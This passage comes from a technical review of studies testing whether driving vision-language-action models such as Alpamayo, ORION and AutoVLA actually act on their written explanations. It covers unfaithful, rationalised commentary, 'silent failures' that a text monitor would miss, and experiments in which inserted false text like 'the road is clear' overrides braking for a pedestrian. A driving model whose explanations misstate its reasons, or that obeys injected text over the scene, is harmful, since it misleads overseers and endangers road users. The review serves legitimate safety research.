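### What the 48.3% includes

The mean consistency between text and trajectory was 48.3%. Of the outputs that mentioned a stop, 37.9% failed the stop rule, and of those that mentioned deceleration, 31.0% failed the deceleration rule. Mayumu and colleagues count 78 mismatches, 50 of which involved a stated stop or deceleration.

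These results are hard to reconcile. If the 78 mismatches came from 78 different outputs that each scored 0, and every other output scored 1, the mean would be 74%. The reported mean of 48.3% is equivalent to about 155 outputs scoring 0. Mayumu and colleagues also classify 160 outputs (53.3%) as having low consistency, but at least 82 of these had no mismatch. They don't explain how they scored an output with no action to check. If it got 0, as unparsed text does under NVIDIA's reward, the mean mixes contradictions with sentences in which the keyword search found no action. The count of 78, about one for every four outputs, is easier to interpret, although the rules may have flagged some of those mismatches by mistake.

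The 37.9% is probably based on few cases. If the 50 mismatches are the failed stops plus the failed decelerations, the rounded percentages fit only one combination: 11 of 29 stops and 39 of 126 decelerations failed. The 95% interval for 11 of 29 is about 20% to 56%, and it should be wider because some of the 29 may be repeated runs of the same clip.

Statements about keeping the lane or shifting slightly within it had a perfect score. Mayumu and colleagues suggest that the decoder handles sideways movement well but has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. This doesn't fit R1's design, because the decoder directly outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second. Mayumu and colleagues also publish no rule for either lane action, so it is unclear what counted as a pass. dedarrow's parked-car example suggests that sideways movement can go wrong too.

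### Whether the named objects were present

Mayumu and colleagues also compared the text with automatic labels of nearby vehicles and people. Of 282 outputs with such labels, 8.9% named something that wasn't there, and 94 left out a pedestrian. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, which combines their scores for objects and actions.

The invented objects are a grounding problem, but it is less clear that the omissions are. NVIDIA's labels deliberately exclude anything that didn't affect the decision, whereas the scoring counts pedestrians as relevant up to 30 m ahead of or behind the car and 15 m to each side, which would include people on the pavement whom the car had already passed. The object score is the number of correctly named objects divided by the number that were either named or relevant. If R1's text correctly names only the lead vehicle as the cause of braking, but a car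 in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement also count as relevant, the score is one third. R1's text can therefore score lower for following the format it was trained on.

### Random variation and blurred images

In another experiment, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered 10% of their area. Both text and trajectory changed in 83.4% of 265 cases, which they classify as faithful. In 14.3%, only the trajectory changed. They call these silent failures, since a person monitoring the text would not notice that the plan had changed.

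Both classifications need a baseline from runs in which the images stay the same. In 88 of the 100 clips, at least one of the three original runs gave different text, even though only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices, had changed.

When three texts are not all identical, two or three of the three possible pairs differ. Two ordinary runs of the same clip therefore gave different texts between 59% and 88% of the time. After the images were degraded, the text differed in 85.3% of cases. If the runs with original and degraded images used different seeds, random variation could account for about two thirds to all of these changes. Mayumu and colleagues don't report controlling for this variation.

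The trajectories have the same problem. The action expert starts from random noise, so two trajectories will almost always differ slightly. Mayumu and colleagues count a trajectory as changed if it moves by more than a threshold δ, but don't give its value. The 97.7% of trajectories that changed may be fragile, as they conclude, or the threshold may have been low enough for ordinary variation to exceed it. The silent failures could likewise be cases where the model produced the same sentence but started the trajectory from different noise.

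### A criterion that irrelevant text can meet

Mayumu and colleagues also propose a mathematical condition for perfect faithfulness:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

Here R is the reasoning, T is the trajectory and X is the input. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the text reveals about the trajectory to someone who already knows the input. They reason that if this is zero, the scene determines the trajectory and the text was not made up afterward.

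But text that has no influence on the trajectory fully meets the condition. Suppose a model at a given junction tosses one coin to choose "stop" or "go" for its text and another to choose its trajectory. The tosses are independent, so the mutual information is zero and the model passes, even though its text and trajectory contradict each other half the time. A second model tosses a single coin, writes the result, and does what it wrote. It fails because its text completely determines its action, which makes the mutual information 1 bit.

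In effect, the condition penalises dependence whenever the text varies for the same scene, as R1's does. Mayumu and colleagues don't measure this quantity. They report instead that low-fidelity outputs had 34.5% more trajectory error than the rest, which could reflect harder scenes.

### Noise, fog and changed explanations

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both at NVIDIA, controlled the random seed by resetting it to the same value before each run. They ran the public R1 on 1,996 scenarios with clean images, then again with each of eight degradations: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, and images made darker or brighter. They counted an explanation as changed if even one word was different, although nearly all the changes involved an action word or an object.

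The explanation changed in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons. The clean and degraded trajectories differed by an average of 21.8 m in those cases and 4.1 m in the others.

These distances are not averages over the points of a trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the deviation as the length of the whole difference between two trajectories:

D = √(Σᵢ dᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the two trajectories at point i. If all 64 points are the same distance apart, D is eight times that distance. A deviation of 21.8 m therefore corresponds to about 2.7 m per point, and 4.1 m to about 0.5 m. The ratio of 5.3 is unaffected, but their threshold for an unsafe deviation, 5 m, looks much less dramatic. They describe it as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, when it could be as little as 0.6 m at every point, some of it along the road.

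The reported correlation between changed explanations and trajectory deviation is 0.99 across the eight types of degradation and 0.53 across individual comparisons. The 0.99 comes from eight points, each an average over 1,996 scenarios. Averaging removes the differences between scenarios and leaves the effect of the severity of the degradation. Heavier noise changes more explanations and moves trajectories further, so the averages rise together.

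The average changes in explanations and trajectories would rise together even if the two changes were unrelated within each scenario. Suppose light noise changes 20% of explanations and 20% of trajectories, chosen independently, and heavy noise changes 50% of each in the same way. The averages then lie on a straight line, but at either noise level, knowing that an explanation changed doesn't help predict whether its trajectory did.

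The 0.53 correlation is the relevant one for judging a single output. Squaring it shows that whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in deviation. That makes it a useful signal, but the relationship is far from near-perfect, as one might assume from the 0.99. The correlation was strongest under light fog (0.64) and weakest under the heaviest noise (0.38), where even outputs with unchanged explanations deviated by 8.6 m.

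A large deviation doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. Darkening the images changed 39% of explanations but increased the distance from the human driver's trajectory by only 0.05 m. Across the eight types, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.80 between the share of changed explanations and the increase in this distance, compared with 0.99 between that share and deviation.

### Two effects of one bad image

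Suppose fog hides the car ahead. R1's text changes from "keep distance to the lead vehicle" to "keep lane", and the planned speed rises. The new text may have caused the higher speed, or the action expert, which also receives the foggy images, may have planned that speed without using the text. Either way, changed explanations and large trajectory deviations would occur together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their result is correlational and that text and trajectory may share an earlier source.

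The fixed seed may have added to the gap. If the language model and the action expert draw on the same stream of random numbers, changing the length of the text changes which numbers the action expert gets, so it starts from different noise. Trajectories would then tend to differ more when the text changed, whatever the text meant. Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't report how the random numbers were shared, so this is only a possibility. Giving the action expert its own fixed noise would rule it out.

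Changed text can still serve as a warning, since a warning only needs to be correlated with the danger. In these tests, it caught 64.7% of deviations above 5 m, with false alarms in 10.2% of the other cases. But detecting a change requires a clean copy of the same image, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, which they have not yet tested.

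They ran one experiment that changed the text but not the images. They limited R1 to a single token of text, which removed the explanation, and had it compute the trajectory. The ADE from the human driver rose from 2.01 to 2.31 m on clean images, and also rose under all eight degradations. Unlike Song and colleagues' training comparisons, this experiment tested one trained model with and without its explanation. The result isn't evidence that the explanation's meaning matters, because R1 learned to plan after writing an explanation, and simply leaving it out could disrupt the trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether meaning matters in Alpamayo 1.5 by replacing the explanation rather than removing it.

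## VLADriveBench: replacing the commentary in ORION and Alpamayo

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs released the VLADriveBench benchmark in June 2026. It replaces a model's text and compares the resulting trajectories. It also measures how often a model's own text agrees with its driving. The team applied both tests to ORION, R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

### One hazard per scene

The scenes run in the CARLA simulator, in clear weather and without other traffic. Each contains one thing the car may have to react to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. In some versions the car doesn't need to react, for example because the stopped car is in the next lane or the pedestrian will have crossed before the car arrives. There is only one possible reason to brake, so it is easy to check whether the text names it.

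Three language models (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5) labelled every text by majority vote. They recorded the stated manoeuvre, whether the text named the hazard, which colour it gave for a traffic light, and whether it mentioned anything that wasn't there. A person independently labelled 200 texts, and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.94 for all four labels. This method is a clear improvement on the keyword search that Mayumu and colleagues used for R1.

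### Agreement as an overlap between sets

Many pairs of text and motion are hard to classify, so Nguyen and colleagues give the model the benefit of the doubt. They translate the text into a set of acceptable actions and the planned motion into another set. The two agree if they have at least one action in common. For most texts, the set depends only on the stated manoeuvre and the car's speed:

| Manoeuvre in the text | Car's speed | Acceptable actions |
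|---|---|---|
| Keep or increase speed | 5 m/s or more | Maintain, accelerate |
| Keep or increase speed | Below 5 m/s | Accelerate |
| Slow down or stop | Above 1 m/s | Decelerate |
| Slow down or stop | 1 m/s or less | Decelerate, maintain |

VLADriveBench classifies the car's motion by comparing its current speed with the target speed that its controller derives from the trajectory. A change of more than 10% counts only as accelerating or decelerating. A smaller change also counts as maintaining, so a slight drop gives the set {maintain, decelerate}. At speeds of 1 m/s or less, the threshold is 0.1 m/s.

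Suppose a car is creeping towards a pedestrian at 0.6 m/s, its text is "slow down for the pedestrian", and its target speed is 0.55 m/s. If the text and the motion each get a single label, the text is "decelerate" and the motion is "maintain", which counts as a mismatch even though no passenger would notice a contradiction. They agree when each gets a set of labels instead, because both sets include "maintain" and "decelerate".

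The rules have some odd results at slightly higher speeds. At 3 m/s, they accept only acceleration for "maintain speed", because the researchers assume that such a slow car is still getting up to speed. A target speed of 3.05 m/s therefore passes, but 2.95 m/s fails, even though the car is doing what the text describes. The score also can't distinguish "maintain speed" from "speed up", since the same sets apply to both.

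A car that waits at a red light for ten seconds produces 100 nearly identical results at ten steps per second. To keep such waits from dominating the average, Nguyen and colleagues divide the route into stretches of 1 m and compute

Agreement = (1/B) Σ_b (agreeing steps in stretch b / all steps in stretch b)

where B is the number of stretches. The whole wait then counts as one stretch.

### ORION's text agrees more often, with exceptions

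All three models had high agreement more than 20 m from the hazard, where they mostly just had to keep going. They differed more as they got closer:

| Scene | ORION, 10–20 m | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 92% | 56% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 90% | 13% | too few cases |
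| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 98% | 82% | 52% |
| Red light | 83% | 77% | 67% | 96% |
| Green light | 84% | 88% | 55% | 50% |
| Stop sign | 74% | 76% | 100% | 95% |

ORION never fell below 74%, while Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13%. But Alpamayo 1.5 did better than ORION in scenes with stop signs and in scenes with pedestrians standing or walking in the car's lane, so ORION's lead depends partly on the mix of scenes.

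ORION's text also often gave the wrong reason, even when the manoeuvre it stated matched the car's motion. When a pedestrian was in the lane 10–20 m ahead, the text mentioned the pedestrian 25% of the time and something imaginary about 60% of the time, yet the stated manoeuvre still agreed with the motion in 82% of cases. Near a red light, ORION gave the wrong colour for nearly half the lights it mentioned. In a manual check of 126 outputs, 14.3% contained answers that contradicted each other, compared with under 0.2% for the Alpamayo models.

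### ORION's questions and its planning token

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *ORION* to connect a language model's reasoning to the trajectory more closely than systems that pass a short command such as "turn left" to a separate planner. ORION compresses the camera images into a few hundred vectors, together with a memory of earlier frames. Its language model then answers three rounds of questions, in which it describes the scene, lists the critical objects and their positions, and states a driving decision with reasons. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next round.

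A fourth round produces no readable answer. It ends in a special planning token, whose vector s summarises everything so far:

s ~ p(s | x_s, x_h, x_q, x_a)

x_s is the current scene, x_h the history, x_q the question and x_a the earlier answers. The planner computes the trajectory from s alone. During training, one small network maps s to a normal distribution and another maps the expert's trajectory to a normal distribution. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence pulls these distributions together, and a decoder turns a sample into future positions.

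All the text and images therefore have to pass through one vector, s, whereas Alpamayo's action expert has access to the stored results for every word and image patch. A single vector doesn't guarantee a tight connection between reasoning and action, because nothing in the training forces s to contain what the answers mean. It could contain only what the images imply about the next few seconds of driving.

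The training probably encouraged this. Fu and colleagues first trained ORION to answer questions, then to plan without the question-answer pairs, and finally to do both. The answers came from Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, which was given the car's next speed and steering decision and had to explain it. Like many of the labels in earlier datasets, these answers are rationalizations of a known action. The text and the trajectory are therefore both trained to match what the expert driver did next.

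Fu and colleagues found that training ORION to answer questions improved its driving. Its success rate on Bench2Drive was 54.6% when it was trained on both question answering and planning, and 44.7% with planning alone. As with ADAPT, this gain doesn't show that the trajectory depends on the text. Fu and colleagues also show scenes in which the trajectory follows the stated decision, and they describe the interpretability as "surprising". These scenes are examples of agreement between text and trajectory, which is common in ORION.

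### Putting other text in the model's place

For ORION, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the answers in the first three rounds and then let the model run the planning round as usual. For Alpamayo, they replaced the one-sentence explanation and had the language model process the new words one by one, so the action expert received the same kind of stored results as if the model had written the words. They kept the images and random numbers the same.

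VLADriveBench checked the procedure by taking out each model's own text and putting it back in. Alpamayo's stored results and trajectories were identical down to the last bit. ORION's trajectories differed by less than 2 mm at three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor. Any larger change must therefore come from the new text, but the check can't establish whether the text's meaning, its length or a particular word is responsible.

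### ORION: a braking text that wasn't about braking

Most of the ORION tests used an empty city street with a green light. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written at a moment when it braked, and inserted it at every step of another run. The stated decision in this text was to keep speed and follow the lane because the road was clear. With the text inserted, the predicted distance over the next three seconds fell at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.437 m. This drop therefore does not show that ORION's predicted motion follows the decision stated in its commentary.

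Shuffling its words into nonsense barely changed the effect, which was 0.429 m. This doesn't fully rule out a response to meaning, because the shuffled text still contains words such as "stationary" and "braking". In a stronger test, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the answers with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length. They chose it because it appeared in all of ORION's texts on this route. The predicted distance fell by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much as with the original answers.

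Texts with an explicit instruction to stop had the opposite effect. The table gives results for a larger set of runs with nine random seeds and for closed-loop driving with three seeds. The nine-seed results differ slightly from the figures above.

| Text in ORION's three answers | Stated decision | Change in predicted distance over 3 s (m) | Average speed in closed loop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
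| ORION's own | Varies | 0.000 | 6.45 |
| Text from the moment it braked | Keep speed | −0.426 | 5.43 |
| The same words, shuffled | None | −0.417 | 5.41 |
| Pedestrian blocking the lane | Stop | +0.187 | 8.17 |
| Animal blocking the lane | Stop | +0.205 | 8.15 |
| Red light ahead | Stop | +0.220 | 8.18 |
| Clear road | Accelerate | +0.172 | 6.35 |
| "depicts", 3 times per answer | None | +0.232 | 8.18 |
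| "depicts", 150 times per answer | None | −3.716 | 3.53 |

ORION drove faster with a text about a red light than with its own text, and just as fast as with "depicts" repeated three times in each answer. The speed increase was the same as with the pedestrian and animal texts, which suggests that those texts didn't speed the car up just because they also described a green light in the first answer.

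The length of the text had a large effect. On a second, suburban route, the predicted distance fell steadily as the number of repetitions rose beyond ten. The stop texts were about half as long as the original braking text, which may partly explain why they had the opposite effect. Length can't be the whole reason, because a long text about a car that posed no threat also made ORION drive faster. The first answer, which made generic remarks about weather and buildings, often had more effect than the other two, including the one that gave the driving decision.

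ORION's planner doesn't use the manoeuvre stated in the text, though it may use the text in other ways. Manalu and colleagues used a paraphrase control on different scenes and likewise found that ORION reacted more to missing or filler text than to changed meaning.

### Alpamayo 1.5: the right direction, but gently

Nguyen and colleagues wrote three one-sentence instructions for Alpamayo: accelerate on a clear road, stop for a pedestrian, and stop for a stationary car. The roads were again empty. The table shows how each sentence changed the predicted distance over two seconds.

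| Model and route | Accelerate | Stop for pedestrian | Stop for car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, city street | +0.083 m | −0.346 m | −0.391 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, suburban street | +0.233 m | −0.334 m | −0.328 m |
| R1 | +0.051 m | −0.043 m | −0.066 m |

Every change is in the direction the text describes. This is the main evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's driving depends on the meaning of its text, since a model that only reacted to unfamiliar wording would not be expected to speed up for one sentence and slow down for the others. Nguyen and colleagues did not shuffle Alpamayo's sentences, so the model may respond only to the opening "Stop" or "Accelerate". Naming a pedestrian had much the same effect as naming a car, so there is no sign that the named cause made a difference.

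The changes are also small for an instruction to stop. Falling 0.39 m behind in two seconds corresponds to extra braking of

a = 2d/t² = 2 × 0.391/2² ≈ 0.2 m/s²

which a passenger would barely feel. The images still showed an empty road, and they evidently outweighed most of the instruction.

In closed loop, small changes can add up. When the text about the stopped car was inserted at every step, the car was 2.1 m behind its normal position after two seconds, 10.2 m after four and 20.1 m after 5.9. By the same formula, the 20.1 m gap is equivalent to steady extra braking of about 1.2 m/s², six times as much as in the single predictions. The difference may come partly from the car's recent motion, which is also an input. Once the car has slowed a little, that input would lead the model to predict further slowing, as it did for the model of Song and colleagues. The gap would then be due to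 both the text and the model's tendency to continue the car's recent motion.

The pedestrian text left the car 14.9 m behind (95% interval 7.9 to 21.9 m). The acceleration text made no measurable difference on this route, perhaps because the car was already going as fast as the road seemed to allow. It made a large difference on the suburban street, where Alpamayo 1.5 had got stuck in all four of its normal runs, with text about imaginary speed bumps and animals. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with the acceleration sentence, the car finished the route every time. The imaginary obstacles had apparently helped to hold the car back, so its driving depended on text that was not grounded in the scene.

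*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reached a different result. It replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that prescribed incompatible behaviour, and the trajectory did not change, whichever inputs the researchers masked. That test used a single scene, so it can't overturn results from two routes and several seeds. But it suggests that the model's use of its text varies between scenes, in ways nobody has systematically measured.

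R1 also responded in the right direction, but its braking responses on the city street were six to eight times smaller in metres than those of Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects as three to five times weaker. They attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received, but no experiment separates its effect from the effects of the stronger language model and the additional training data.

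### Why agreement and dependence came apart

ORION's text and trajectory agree because both depend on the same images. A car stopped ahead leads to "slow down" in the answers and, through the planning token, to a shorter trajectory. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the text but not the images in the empty-street scene, the text and trajectory no longer agreed.

Alpamayo 1.5's low agreement has more to do with timing. Suppose its text becomes "stop for the car" when the other car is 40 m ahead. The vehicle responds early, slows to 2 m/s by the time it is 15 m away, and then creeps forward at a steady speed while the text stays the same. The score counts each of these later metres as a mismatch, because above 1 m/s only deceleration matches an instruction to stop. Yet the text may have caused the earlier slowing.

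The lowest score in the table, 13%, fits this pattern. Alpamayo 1.5 received it in scenes where its text always mentioned the stopped car. There were too few observations within 10 m to score, presumably because the model had usually stopped before it got that close.

The controllers may have added to the difference between the models. When Alpamayo 1.5 was travelling at 2–4 m/s, the main label for its planned motion was "maintain" in 2,124 of 2,125 cases, whether the text was about accelerating or slowing down. This is suspicious because any car that stops has to slow down through those speeds. At 3 m/s, a drop of up to 0.3 m/s counts as both maintaining and decelerating. If Alpamayo's target speed applies to the next tenth of a second, even braking at 3 m/s² would stay within that limit, and agreement could depend on very small differences between the target speed and the current one. ORION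 used a different controller, whose target speed may look further ahead. Nguyen and colleagues don't report enough about the two controllers to settle this, but part of ORION's lead in agreement could come from how they measured it.

### False text in front of a real obstacle

Text that can slow a car on an empty road may also keep a car moving when it should stop. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in simulation with Alpamayo 1.5, which always stopped for the obstacles when it used its own text. They inserted a false statement that the road was clear. This usually overrode the braking for a pedestrian, who takes up little of the image, and did so slightly more often when the pedestrian stood near the kerb than in the middle of the lane. It had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

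Nguyen and colleagues conclude that above some threshold of visual salience, the model follows the images rather than the text. But they ran only four trials for each obstacle, and the results for the two pedestrian positions differed by a single trial, so the comparison between them is weak evidence. Even the result for the stopped car is uncertain, because if the false text overrode the braking half the time, four trials in a row without an override would still happen about once in 16 attempts. A car and a pedestrian also differ in more than size, and the model may have learned to treat them differently.

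The tests use images from the CARLA simulator, where ORION learned to drive. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving, so these artificial images are unfamiliar to them and probably influence them less than real ones would, which lets the text influence them more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of Alpamayo's responses as upper bounds. They expect the direction of the responses to hold on real images, and Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changes in the text's meaning on real recordings. The unfamiliar images may also have lowered Alpamayo's agreement score, so the comparison with ORION isn't quite fair on either response size or agreement.

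### Following the text or being safe from it

Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. Text that governs the action, as it partly does in Alpamayo 1.5, can explain the driving, but its mistakes can also cause driving mistakes. If the text has little influence on the action, which is how they describe ORION's text, its mistakes do less harm, but it doesn't explain the driving.

The first half of this is convincing. Wrong text is also common enough to matter. *Drive the Thoughts* collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in scenes reconstructed from real drives, and human annotators judged 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because they made a claim that the images didn't support. The collection deliberately covers many kinds of manoeuvre, so the rate on ordinary roads could be lower.

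ORION is insensitive to the meaning of its text, but it is not robust to changes in that text. Repeating one word 150 times per answer shortened its three-second plan by 3.7 m, and a warning about a pedestrian raised its average speed by more than a quarter. A model that ignored its text would have driven the same way each time. ORION therefore has some of the risk of a model that depends on its commentary, even though the commentary does not explain its driving.

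It might help to compare text and trajectory while the car is driving, and to intervene when they conflict. In *Drive the Thoughts*, the trajectory failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre for 26 of the 100 reliable texts. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. But this check can't detect an error when the car follows a false text. If the text is "the road is clear" and the car drives on towards a pedestrian, the two agree. Catching that error requires checking the text against the scene before the trajectory depends on it.

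Nguyen and colleagues also suggest limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. One simple version would let the text add braking but never cancel it. A false "road is clear" could then no longer override a stop prompted by the images. But text about imaginary speed bumps and animals, as on the suburban street, could still slow the car.

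## Four models tested by rewriting their reasons and erasing objects

Nguyen and colleagues tested the Alpamayo models on simulated images, which were unlike anything in their training. Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, used recordings of real driving to run text replacement tests on ORION, R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and a fourth model, AutoVLA. They also erased objects that three of these models had given as reasons, and checked whether the text and trajectory changed to match.

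The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM's validation set for AutoVLA and ORION, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset, for AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. All four models ran with their released weights and no further training, and most results used three random seeds.

### AutoVLA: movements as extra words

In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) added 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of a small Qwen2.5-VL model. Each token stands for half a second of movement, given as a distance forward, a distance sideways and a change of heading. The model writes its reasoning and then, in the same output, ten action tokens that make up a five-second trajectory. The team took the set of movements from recorded traffic, and a trajectory rebuilt from it is off by about 2 cm on average.

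The probability of each action token depends on everything before it:

p(a₁, …, a₁₀ | z, o) = Πₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, z, o)

Here z is the text and o is the other inputs: images from three cameras, the car's speed, acceleration and past movements, and a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left". The text has a direct path to the trajectory, but so does everything in o.

AutoVLA has a fast mode and a slow mode. In the fast mode, it outputs a short fixed phrase indicating that no reasoning is needed, then the action tokens. In the slow mode, it first describes the scene, picks out important objects, predicts what they will do and states a decision. The fast mode takes about 1 second per plan and the slow mode takes over 10. A larger model wrote most of the reasoning in the training data, and its prompt included the manoeuvre the driver had actually made, so these texts are rationalizations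 too.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the model further with GRPO, using the reward

r = r_driving − λ · r_length

The first term scores the trajectory and the second increases with the length of the reasoning. Neither rewards agreement between the trajectory and the reasoning. This training raised the driving score by 10.6% and cut the running time by two thirds, as the model learned to skip reasoning in simple scenes.

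### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues let each model write its own text, then changed the text in one of five ways and had the model recompute the trajectory from the same images.

| Edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The text disappears | An empty text |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens replace the text, in the same number | A column of dots |
| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces the original | "Slow down" for speed bumps becomes "accelerate" to keep up with the car ahead |
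| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | "Nudge left" round a truck on the right becomes "nudge right" round a truck on the left |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision | "Stop" for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed |

Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote the mistakes and paraphrases. Qwen3.5 sorted the stated decisions by speed and direction so the researchers could check whether a mistake or negation had changed the decision.

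They then applied the paraphrase control scene by scene:

Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

D is the ADE or FDE, and a_own is the trajectory that follows the model's own text. A negative Δ means the paraphrase moved the trajectory further than the edit did.

Subtracting the paraphrase effect is sensible, but it can understate the effect of meaning, because distances in different directions don't simply add up. Suppose that new wording alone moves a point on the trajectory 1 m sideways, and that the new meaning moves it 1 m forward. The point moves √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 m. Subtracting 1 m for the paraphrase leaves 0.41 m, less than half the effect of the meaning. The error is largest for models that react strongly to wording. The published results give only the differences, so readers can't tell how large the paraphrase effects were.

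### Missing text and changed meaning

The table shows the average ADE in metres, minus the paraphrase effect. The last column shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the camera images.

| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
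| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Deletion and filler had the two largest effects in all three of their rows. For ORION, this fits the finding in VLADriveBench that shuffled text slowed the car as much as the original text did. The filler has as many tokens as the text it replaces, so length can't explain its effect here.

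Meaning does affect AutoVLA, since the mistake edit moved its trajectory by 0.2 to 0.26 m. The comparison is also uneven. Deletion removes the whole text, but the three edits of meaning change only the part of AutoVLA's text that justifies the action. The scene description remains and may contradict the new decision. In ORION, the edits change the justification after the recommended action. If the recommendation stays, the model receives advice to slow down followed by a reason to speed up. An Alpamayo explanation is a single sentence, and the edits replace all of it.

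Empty text is also an unusual input for AutoVLA, which learned to plan after either full reasoning or the fixed phrase of its fast mode. Unless the researchers left that phrase in, deleting the text created a situation absent from its training. AutoVLA's plans may depend more on a familiar format than on its reasoning, which the researchers could have tested by inserting the fast-mode phrase. The shift also doesn't mean that the plans got worse. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that AutoVLA's planning improved slightly on another set of recordings when the researchers cut off its reasoning.

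Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. All three edits that changed the explanation's meaning moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more, while deleting the explanation moved the trajectory no further than rewording did. The model can apparently reach almost the same plan from the images and the car's recent motion without an explanation, so a correct one adds little.

Two other studies support the first half of this. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* found that Alpamayo 1.5 planned slightly better when its trajectory decoder had no access to the explanation. In *CausalDriveBench*, leaving out the reasoning hardly changed the plans of two driving models that still had images and recent motion. Its result for contradictory text came from a single scene, so that result is weaker evidence than an average over hundreds of real events.

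R1's results are harder to interpret. It responded to the mistake edit almost as strongly as Alpamayo 1.5, but only weakly to the other two edits that changed the meaning. A mistake keeps the objects in the scene and changes what the car does about them, whereas a swap can mention speed bumps that aren't there, so R1 may give less weight to text that doesn't fit the images. The responses may also differ because the edits call for manoeuvres of different sizes. Alpamayo 1.5 has a newer language model than R1, although Manalu and colleagues describe the two Alpamayo models as differing only in their post-training.

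These averages are reported without confidence intervals, and differences of a few centimetres, such as that between 0.022 and −0.018 m for ORION, probably mean nothing. The averages could also hide large variation between scenes. A mean of 0.6 m might come from a modest shift in every scene or from a 3 m shift in one scene out of five. ADE also has no direction, so it can't show whether a trajectory moved the way the new text called for. For Alpamayo 1.5, the evidence on direction still comes from simulation.

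### Blank cameras as a yardstick

Metres are hard to compare across these models, because AutoVLA plans 5 seconds ahead and the Alpamayo models plan 6.4. Manalu and colleagues therefore divide each effect by the same model's response to blank camera images. For the mistake edit in Alpamayo 1.5, the result is

0.639 m / 3.28 m ≈ 0.19

so changing the stated decision moved the plan about 19% as far as taking away the cameras did. This was the largest effect of any edit of meaning, and they conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving.

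But a model that follows its text can score well above or below 100%, depending on how large a change the new text requires. At the invented crossing, the change from braking to steady speed has an ADE of 7.1 m, so a model with a blank-camera response of 3.28 m would score over 200% if it made the change in full. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" might require an average shift of only 0.6 m, and the same model would score 18% for making it in full. A score of 19% could therefore mean that a model follows the text completely when the changes are small, or only slightly when they are large. The published results don't show which, because they aren't broken down by type of manoeuvre.

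Blanking the cameras is also a much cruder intervention than editing a sentence, because it removes the lanes, the signals and every other road user at once. The model still has the car's recent motion, which Song and colleagues found can be enough to produce a good plan. On a straight, empty road, a model without images can continue as before, so blanking the cameras will change its plan little even if it normally makes full use of its images.

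It is also unclear whether the models wrote new text for the blank images. If they did, that text may account for part of the 3.28 m. The effects of images and text are hard to separate in the Alpamayo models anyway because, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert draws on both together at every layer.

It would be better to compare the change in a model's trajectory with the distance between its original trajectory and one that carries out the new decision. This comparison, which Language2Drive used for opposing instructions, shows directly how much of the requested change the model made. Even then, a small response wouldn't always be a fault, because most of the edited texts contradict what the cameras show.

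The choice of yardstick matters mainly for the claim that the effects are small. It doesn't affect the ranking of edits within one model, and it makes little difference to the comparison between R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, whose blank-camera responses are nearly equal.

### Erasing the stated reason

For the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues needed scenes where a model's text attributed its action to one removable object. Most DriveLM scenes had no such object, so they used PhysicalAI-AV and left out ORION. The objects differed between models because the models' stated reasons differed.

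They first identified the object mentioned in the text. A detector found it in the first frame where it was visible, and two other models outlined it and tracked it through the later frames, in every camera view that showed it. People then checked and corrected the outlines.

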